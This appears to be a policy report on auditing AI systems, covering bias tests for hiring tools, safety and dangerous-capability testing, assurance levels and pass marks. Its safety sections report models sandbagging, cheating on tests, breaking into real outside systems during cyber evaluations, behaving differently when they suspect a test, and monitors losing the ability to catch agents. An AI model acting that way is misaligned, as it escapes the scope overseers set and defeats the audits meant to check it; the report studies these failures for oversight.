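Unlike these measures, a paired test can show whether the tool is reacting to a person's group or to something else about them. The auditor gives the system two versions of the same case that differ only in a name or another marker of group membership, and compares the answers. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same idea to test employers in a résumé experiment published in 2004. The method suits language models particularly well because an auditor can submit thousands of near-identical applications, which would make a human employer suspicious.

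Suppose an auditor has a language model screen 500 pairs of applications, each pair identical except that one copy has a man's name and the other a woman's. The model accepts both copies in 100 pairs and rejects both in 330. In 45 pairs it accepts only the man's copy, and in 25 only the woman's. The selection rates are 29% for men and 25% for women, and the impact ratio of 0.86 would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the qualifications in each pair are identical, so the 45 to 25 split is evidence that the name affects the decision. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a careful auditor would also run each copy several times to see how many of the 70 mismatches would have occurred even if the names were the same. Using many names also helps, since a single name may suggest a person's age or social class as well as their sex.

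Paired tests also have a large gap, because they miss bias that comes through traits associated with sex or race. The garden centre's tool scored women lower because it gave extra credit for unbroken employment. Changing the name on an application would not have changed its score, so the tool would have passed a paired test perfectly despite an impact ratio of 0.70. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino make a similar point about language skills, which can stand in for race even when a model is not given anyone's race. An auditor needs the paired test to find a direct reaction to the marker, and the impact ratio to find the effect of traits associated with it.

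In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a looser version of a paired test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They had the model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters for each group, and gave them all the same choice between two reasonable options in an everyday situation. They tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or politics, and found 506 cases with statistically significant differences between the groups' choices. In 20 of the cases about race, the choice was between a formal channel, such as an online booking form, and an informal one, such as a text message. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters, and the difference was in the same direction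 in 15 of the 20 cases.

Chance alone could account for roughly 150 of the 506 cases, because the researchers were searching for bias and, when a situation produced no clear difference, could have the model rewrite it up to three times and try again. They state that the collection doesn't estimate how common bias is. The characters also had different backgrounds, personalities and preferences, so the test changed much more than a name. Because the model was playing these characters rather than judging them, the results are evidence of the assumptions it attaches to a group, and only indirect evidence of how it would treat a job applicant.

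In one study, two researchers read each situation without knowing which characteristic it was meant to test. If both could guess, the wording itself might be prompting the stereotype, so the case went to a joint review, which rejected 26 of 40. This precaution would be worth copying in any paired test.

### Race and sex together

An audit that examines race and sex separately can miss bias against a particular combination. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 30 white men, 20 white women, 20 black men and 30 black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 25%, and so do black and white applicants, so every ratio is 1. But when the auditor compares all four groups, white women and black men each have a ratio of 0.67. New York's rule requires these combined categories as well as the separate ones.

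Combining categories makes the groups smaller, and small groups give unreliable rates. The New York rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still justify the exclusion and publish the category's numbers and selection or scoring rate, as the National Law Review explained.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exception because it excludes some of the people the law exists to protect. In census figures they cite, people of two or more races, not counting Hispanic residents, make up 3.4% of New Yorkers, which is enough to stay in the calculation. When race is combined with sex, the group splits into 1.83% and 1.57%, both below 2%, so the auditor could leave out both halves if the applicants resembled the city's population. But 2% of 1,000 applicants is only 20 people, so a single decision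 moves the selection rate by five percentage points. Reporting small groups' results without applying a pass mark to them seems better than hiding them or failing a tool over one applicant.

Combined groups also matter when a company repairs a tool. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tried several standard methods of reducing bias on prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Whenever a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point, Tomar checked the combined groups. In 69.9% of these cases, either the gap between combined groups widened or accuracy fell for the worst-served combined group. The baseline was also high. Rerunning the unrepaired model with a different random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) gave 55.0% on the same check.

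One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, accounted for nearly all of the excess and also lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. A re-audit after such a repair should check overall accuracy as well as the gaps, since a company can close a gap by making the tool worse for everyone.

### When applicants don't give their race or sex

All the group comparisons above depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and many applicants decline to say. New York's rule requires the auditor to report how many people are missing for this reason, but to calculate the impact ratio from everyone else. Leaving them out makes little difference if they resemble the other applicants, but can reverse the result if they don't.

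Suppose 100 men, 100 women and 60 people who didn't state their sex apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men, 45 of the women and 10 of the others. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90 whatever the sex of the other 60, because it leaves them out. If all 60 were women, the women's rate would be 55 of 160, or 34%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 60 were men, the men's rate would be 60 of 160, or 37.5%, which is lower than the women's 45%.

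According to Gerchick and colleagues, if a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are missing from the data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Both limits assume that every missing applicant belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For the women in the example, this gives a selection rate between 28% and 66%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be from 0.56 to 1.31.

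Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula to New York audits that disclosed the number of missing people. If all the missing people belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this extreme assumption is unlikely to hold. If the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. These figures show how much the missing data could lower the ratios, but they don't show that the tools were biased.

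In Tomar's experiments, hiding some people's race and sex changed which repair the audit recommended less often than simply rerunning the audit did (37.3% of the time overall, against 53.8%). But Tomar hid the labels only while building and adjusting the models, and used the full set to measure the results. A real auditor doesn't have the full set, so the finding doesn't show that an impact ratio is reliable when a third of the applicants are missing.

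Gerchick and colleagues recommend an easy partial remedy, which is for audits to also publish selection rates for the people who didn't answer. The New York rule doesn't require this. In the example, knowing that the tool selected 10 of the 60 narrows the women's possible selection rate to between 30% and 50%. If the men's rate is still held at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so the auditor would need more applicants to state their sex before recording a pass or a fail.

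## How safety is tested

Bias auditors can use records of ordinary decisions, because a system such as a hiring tool makes thousands of them. Serious safety failures are rarer, and an auditor of a general-purpose model may not know in advance what form they will take. Safety testing methods therefore depend on whether a system performs one task or many.

### Systems with one job

A safety audit of a system that reads scans or drives a car mostly consists of counting errors. The auditor collects cases from the conditions in which people use the system, establishes the right answer for each by independent means, such as a biopsy, and counts how often the system was wrong. The auditor needs to count misses and false alarms separately because their consequences differ. A missed tumour may be fatal, while a false alarm causes a fortnight of worry, and enough false alarms lead doctors to ignore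 the system.

The provider's own figures may come from conditions quite different from those in which the system is used. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the tool against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The researchers also calculated how often the tool gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63.

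A system that works well at first can also get worse. In April 2020 the same hospital turned off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the tool was raising false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

To check whether a system has become less accurate, an auditor repeats the same measurement on new cases and keeps the old cases for comparison. Suppose software that reads scans missed 6% of tumours last year and misses 10% this year. The auditor runs last year's scans through the current software. If it misses 10% of those too, an update has probably made it worse. If it still misses 6%, the scans have changed, perhaps because the hospital bought new scanners. The correct answers can be hard to establish, though. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the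 patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Error counts measure a system's behaviour but not the procedures around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* therefore proposes a process that adds interviews with everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric covering each stage from the decision to build a system to monitoring it. The researchers tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found early signs that it identifies problems specific to each system, but did not try to show that better procedures lead to better results.

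### What a clean record proves

An auditor may run thousands of tests and see no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives a limit on how high it could be. If the system fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate that would make this chance only 5%:

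(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A system that failed once in every 1,000 cases on average would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

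Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on the job. A hospital network that reads a million scans a year could still have up to 1,000 failures. For driving, the rate would be far too high. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a major software update along the way would arguably restart the count. Auditors of driverless cars therefore need to look at more common events too, such as crashes that cause injuries.

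The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 test images consist of 30 slightly altered versions of each of 100 photographs, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would support a limit no lower than 3%.

The second assumption fails completely when attacks are deliberate. If one phrasing in a million gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, a random sample of 3,000 phrasings will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. This is one reason general-purpose models need other kinds of tests.

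### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures whether a model could do something dangerous if nothing prevented it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour among the areas that its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested. In a typical cyber test, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

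If a model fails a hard enough set of tasks, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability, but such tasks are difficult to find. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tried to put a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The attempt failed because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

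For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the developer: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, run over ten working days. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the developer's figures.

Test scores can understate a model's abilities if it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or overstate them if it cheats. AISI built an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

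Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a later AISI test of Mythos 5. The model was tested with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off, and in 9 of 43 runs it did affect real people and organisations by going beyond the test's intended scope. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. A law that requires these tests every year would need to allow for the danger of the tests themselves, and for delays when a testing body has to stop.

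### Tests of safeguards

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding filters that block dangerous answers. Auditors test these safeguards by trying to break them. They often look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safety rules on many questions rather than just one.

When it announced AISI's first trends report in December 2025, the UK government said the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

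Reporting the result as the effort an attacker needs makes sense, because all of those systems would have failed if any successful attack counted as a failure. But this measure also depends on the attackers' skill. Testers might need six hours to break a model's safeguards one year and two hours the next because they had improved, even if the safeguards were the same. To compare successive audits, an auditor would have to repeat the old attacks as well as try new ones.

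### Security and incident records

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to set up, but records can show what a model did in others. An auditor can examine who is able to copy the model, how well the developer isolates it during testing, what monitors flagged and how staff responded.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that this work depends on searching the right records. During cyber tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a configuration error gave them internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

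Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about this type of incident, but the scan wouldn't find a model that had misbehaved entirely inside the company's network. The gap in the first search came to light only through preparations for an outside review, which is a good argument for having such reviews.

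### Checking a developer against its own framework

An auditor can also check whether a developer has kept the promises in its published safety framework, as the Illinois law will require. The auditor looks for evidence that the developer met each commitment, such as adding protections once a model reaches a certain capability.

Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold is often the hard part. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, so poor access alone does not explain the uncertainty.

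Developers can also change their frameworks between audits. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company could comply with a different standard each year, so an auditor should report changes to the framework alongside the findings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over an earlier change, when the company dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The critic Nathan Calvin counted this against Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility. A framework written before anyone understood a risk may well need revising, but an audit against a company's own promises is much weaker if the company can withdraw the most demanding ones.

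### Four levels of assurance

Safety audits can be shallow or deep, and a reader can't tell which from the conclusion alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
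| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

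The levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the company. A developer could do well in an AAL-1 audit and badly in an AAL-2 audit because the deeper audit found more. At every level, the auditor should consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

Some recent work covers more than single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally.

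The top two levels matter for any law that would suspend a model after a failed audit. An auditor who can't rule out deception has to trust the company to some extent, and a company whose model could be suspended has more reason to hide bad results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report also discusses misalignment at length, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its defences would probably limit the harm from narrower problems. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and studies of training processes deliberately designed so that they might produce misalignment. Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if pervasive misalignment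 did exist undetected, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe in that case.

In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

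Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

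This is much weaker reassurance than "low risk" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, that conclusion may not hold for a more capable successor, even if nothing has gone wrong with the safeguards. And if the methods might give the same result at a higher level of risk, repeating them every year may not reveal the increase.

Anthropic concedes some of the same problems. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow, and that some misalignment appears only in particular, hard-to-find situations.

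In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or just better at those tests. Cotra still sees verification and auditing as valuable roles for outside groups. The objection applies most strongly to a numerical pass mark for misalignment, and much less to checking whether a company kept its promises or reported its incidents.

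### When a model suspects a test

Any audit of behaviour assumes that a system will act in use roughly as it did in the test. A sepsis tool cannot tell a test from real use, but the most capable language models often suspect that they are being tested, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

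An invented example shows how much weaker the evidence from a pass can be when a model recognises the tests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the audit, and a dangerous model that can't recognise the tests passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model can recognise most of the tests and behaves well in them, so that it passes 90% of the time, the chance drops only to about 9%.

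Running more tests of the same kind without a failure would lower the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate. But that limit would apply only to situations that the model classifies as tests, so the extra tests wouldn't show how often it fails in other situations.

A well-behaved model might notice a test and act as it would anyway, so suspecting a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour. But a model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real systems. A failed test is therefore still worth investigating, though it may not show how the model would behave with real customers.

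One partial check is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and compare how it behaves when that reasoning mentions a possible test with how it behaves when it doesn't. This works only if the written reasoning reliably reflects what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

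Auditors can also make tests more realistic, or examine records of real work, where a model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Any harm in those records has already happened, so they are more useful for deciding whether a model should stay in use than whether to release it.

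## What counts as passing

Even when an audit measures a system accurately, someone has to decide what result is good enough. Legislators have five main options. They can require publication of the results without setting a pass mark, set a fixed numerical threshold, require the system to do better than the people or older process it replaced, hold the developer to its own commitments, or require conformity with a technical standard.

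In an invented example, a hotel chain uses a tool to choose which applicants get a phone interview. Last year 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool chose 200 men and 156 women. The women's impact ratio, their selection rate divided by the men's, was 0.78. The year before, with the same numbers of applicants, the chain's recruiters chose 200 men and 140 women, a ratio of 0.70. The tool's provider has publicly promised a ratio of at least 0.75 and holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

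| Pass mark | Who sets it | Result for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None, but results must be public | Nobody | Cannot fail if the chain publishes the ratio |
| A ratio of at least 0.80 | Legislature or regulator | Fails, by four women |
| Better than the recruiters | Legislature or regulator, using the chain's old records | Passes, 0.78 against 0.70 |
| The provider's own commitments | The provider | Passes, 0.78 against 0.75 |
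| A technical standard (ISO/IEC 42001) | A standards committee | Passes, whatever the ratio |

### What each pass mark rewards

If the law sets no pass mark, as in New York City, the chain only has to publish its figures. This rewards disclosure, but any pressure to improve must come from applicants, journalists, clients or courts. If nobody reads the figures, a company can comply for years with a terrible ratio.

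An audit can end in a pass without requiring a minimum ratio. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue that an outside audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that its readers can act on it. They worked at BABL AI, an audit company, and wrote criteria for its New York audits. The criteria require the audited company to disclose the ratio for every disadvantaged group, put someone in charge of bias risks and complete a risk assessment. The last two go beyond what the city requires, but no criterion sets a minimum ratio. The hotel chain's tool could pass at 0.78, and so could one at 0.40 if the company had done the analysis properly. A pass means that the published number is trustworthy, but a job applicant could easily take it to mean that the tool is fair.

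A fixed threshold rewards providers for reaching it, even if they do so without making the tool fairer. The hotel tool would pass if it chose four more women, which the provider could achieve by finding out why it undervalues women's applications. But the tool would also pass if it chose five fewer men. The ratio would then be 15.6% divided by 19.5%, which is exactly 0.80, and no woman would be better off. The provider could also have the tool choose four weak female candidates whom the recruiters are sure to turn down after the phone interview. Once the ratio reaches 0.80, the provider gains nothing from raising it to 0.95.

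The Illinois test of substantial compliance holds a provider to its own commitments, which encourages it to keep its promises but also to promise little. If this provider had promised a ratio of 0.90, the same tool would have failed, and the provider could pass the next audit just by lowering the promise. A legislature can limit the problem by setting minimum commitments, or by having auditors apply the strictest version of the provider's commitments in force during the year.

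If passing means conforming to a technical standard, providers are rewarded for meeting whatever the standard covers, which for AI is mostly orderly management. A provider can hire consultants to write the policies, train its staff to follow them and get its certificate without changing how its tool scores anyone.

### Comparing a system with the people it replaced

There is a good argument for comparing the tool with the recruiters rather than with a fixed limit, since the recruiters may do worse. If the chain stops using the tool because its ratio is 0.78, the applications go back to recruiters whose ratio was 0.70, and 16 fewer out of every 1,000 women get an interview.

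The two ratios may not be comparable, though, because the recruiters' came from one year's applicants and the tool's from the next year's. If the women who applied in the second year had more hotel experience, the recruiters might have reached 0.78 as well. A fair test would give both the same applications, but the recruiters may have left by the time of the audit. The auditor could pay other recruiters to screen a sample of old applications, but people who know they are in a bias audit will probably be more careful than usual.

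The baseline also becomes outdated. In the fifth annual audit, the chain would still be comparing its tool with a process it abandoned five years earlier, and a tool that never improved would pass every time. One remedy is to raise the baseline after each audit so that the tool also has to match its own best result, but a lucky year would then make the next audit unfairly hard.

This test is also easiest for employers with the worst records. A tool with a ratio of 0.55 passes where recruiters had 0.50, while a tool with 0.90 fails where careful recruiters had reached 0.95. Women who apply to employers with the worst records therefore get the least protection, although they need it most. A regulator could avoid this by using the record of a competent employer in the same trade, but someone would have to collect that record.

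A comparison at one employer also doesn't measure the effect of many employers buying the same tool. Suppose a woman applies to ten hotel chains whose recruiters each choose 14% of women and decide independently. Her chance of getting no interview is 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. If all ten chains use the tool and it gives her the same result each time, that chance rises to 84%. For a man, it rises from 11% to 80%. These assumptions are extreme, since recruiters often agree with each other and a tool may score an applicant differently for different jobs. But they show that a tool can improve the impact ratio at every employer while leaving far more people of both sexes with no interview anywhere.

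The human comparison therefore seems more useful for deciding what to do about a failing tool than for deciding whether it has failed.

### What the technical standards specify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside body can certify that it does so, and certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so a provider that advertises its hiring tool as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" overstates what was certified.

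The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance. It groups risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests what to do under each, including testing for harmful bias. It doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* classes both documents as tools mainly for organisations to govern themselves. They may well help a company find problems, but neither provides a pass mark for a hiring tool.

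Europe's standards will carry more legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has asked for "harmonised" standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the corresponding part of the AI Act. They can still challenge this, but they bear the burden of proof.

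The first of these, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing most of these standards, announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation. The Commission wanted a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions differ from the Act's. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again, because the British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, maps the Act's obligations to their existing system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard is about procedures, so the hotel tool's provider could satisfy it whether the tool's ratio was 0.78 or 0.40.

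The standards that deal more directly with how a system behaves are still drafts. Those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for cybersecurity, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for logging. The draft on bias dates from November. The duties these standards support begin in December 2027 for hiring tools. That leaves little time, because the Commission must review each standard before it has legal effect.

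Even when finished, these standards may contain few numerical thresholds. The AI Act requires a provider to reduce risks until what remains is judged acceptable. The draft on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the provider to set objective criteria for what is acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the decision is left to the provider. The bias draft, as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies may also have some say in which bias counts. Conforming to a standard could therefore be much like complying with the developer's own commitments, although the developer would have to document its reasons and give an auditor evidence for them.

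It therefore matters who writes the standards. Lam and colleagues warn that companies may capture the process and shape the rules in their own interests. The European committee includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, but a complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public could not see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. The Ombudsman called these significant issues because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November she asked the Commission to improve transparency.

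The rush to finish has also shortened the usual checks. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the comment stage. Any comments are then held for the next version. Even if someone notices that a standard would pass a dangerous system, the first edition may take effect without the correction.

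### Serious and minor findings

An audit with many requirements can produce failures of very different importance. Suppose one provider has six adverse findings, including an unsigned policy, an old contact address and a late training record. Another has only one, that its hospital software misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. A law that only counted failures would treat the first provider as more dangerous.

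Auditors in older fields grade what they find. Financial auditors judge whether an error is material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and Lam and colleagues expect AI auditors to make similar judgements. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides nonconformities into major ones, which affect the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor ones, which do not. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has fixed any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the organisation's plan for fixing it. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can count as a major one if together they show a systemic failure.

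For an AI system, the grade of a finding could depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, the two components of risk in the draft European standard. The number of people affected and whether the harm can be undone also matter. A paperwork finding can still be serious. For example, if the only bias test of a new version is missing, nobody knows whether the tool is safe to use.

Grading would also soften the effect of a fixed limit. With a ratio of 0.78, the hotel tool chose four too few women, and with 0.40 it would have chosen 80 too few, but both count as failures. A regulator could treat a ratio just below 0.80 as a minor finding that needs correcting, and one below, say, 0.60 as a major one. A graded rubric like the one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* can also show whether a provider that keeps failing is improving. However, a law that imposes penalties still has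 to specify which grade is too low.

If audit findings are graded, a provider facing suspension for a major finding will press the auditor to call it minor. The law should therefore list some failures that always count as major, and require auditors to publish their reasons for grading the rest as they do.

### Fixed limits or standards set by context

The main arguments for a fixed limit are clarity and equal treatment. A provider can check before the audit whether its tool will pass. Two tools with the same ratio get the same result, regardless of their makers' wealth or the quality of their lawyers. A fixed limit also makes repeated failure easier to identify, because the requirement stays the same from one audit to the next.

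No single number suits every use. An error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts invoices would be unacceptable in software that reads medical scans. For some harms, nobody has a defensible number. The European Union faced this problem in 2026, when it banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images, or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, in each specific case. This standard rises as safeguards improve, without new legislation. But a provider can't be certain beforehand that it meets the standard, and two authorities may judge the same safeguards differently.

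A regulator can resolve much of this conflict by setting a separate limit for each use before the audit and publishing the reasons. The limit then takes context into account but is the same for every tool of the same kind. For the hotel chain, 0.78 would be a failure that the provider has to correct, but the recruiters' 0.70 would be a good reason to let the chain keep using the tool in the meantime.

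A numerical pass threshold won't work for the most capable general-purpose models, because researchers can't yet measure their worst risks well enough to set one. For these models, regulators will probably have to rely on developers' own commitments for some time, with minimum requirements for what those commitments contain.

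## Who does the audit, who pays and what they can see

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor who applies the law's pass mark. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rank auditors by who controls them. An organisation that reviews itself is at the bottom, followed by a second team under the same managers and then by an outside firm that the organisation pays. At the top is an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable access rights. Most outside audits of algorithms are one step below the top. The Illinois audits will be too, because developers there will hire their own auditors.

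### When the client picks the auditor

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. Suppose a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.79 if the auditor counts withdrawn applications and 0.81 if not, and the rules don't specify which method to use. The provider can ask several firms how they treat withdrawn applications before hiring one. The firms that leave them out get the work, and each can defend its choice. Firms also compete on price, so if the provider only needs a signed report, a firm that checks the raw data will lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't.

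A lenient audit is worth more to a company when the penalty for failing is larger. Where the law only requires companies to publish the results, as in New York City, a lenient audit spares them some embarrassment. If failing twice took a product off the market, a lenient audit could protect the company's main source of income.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants with high potential to pollute. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

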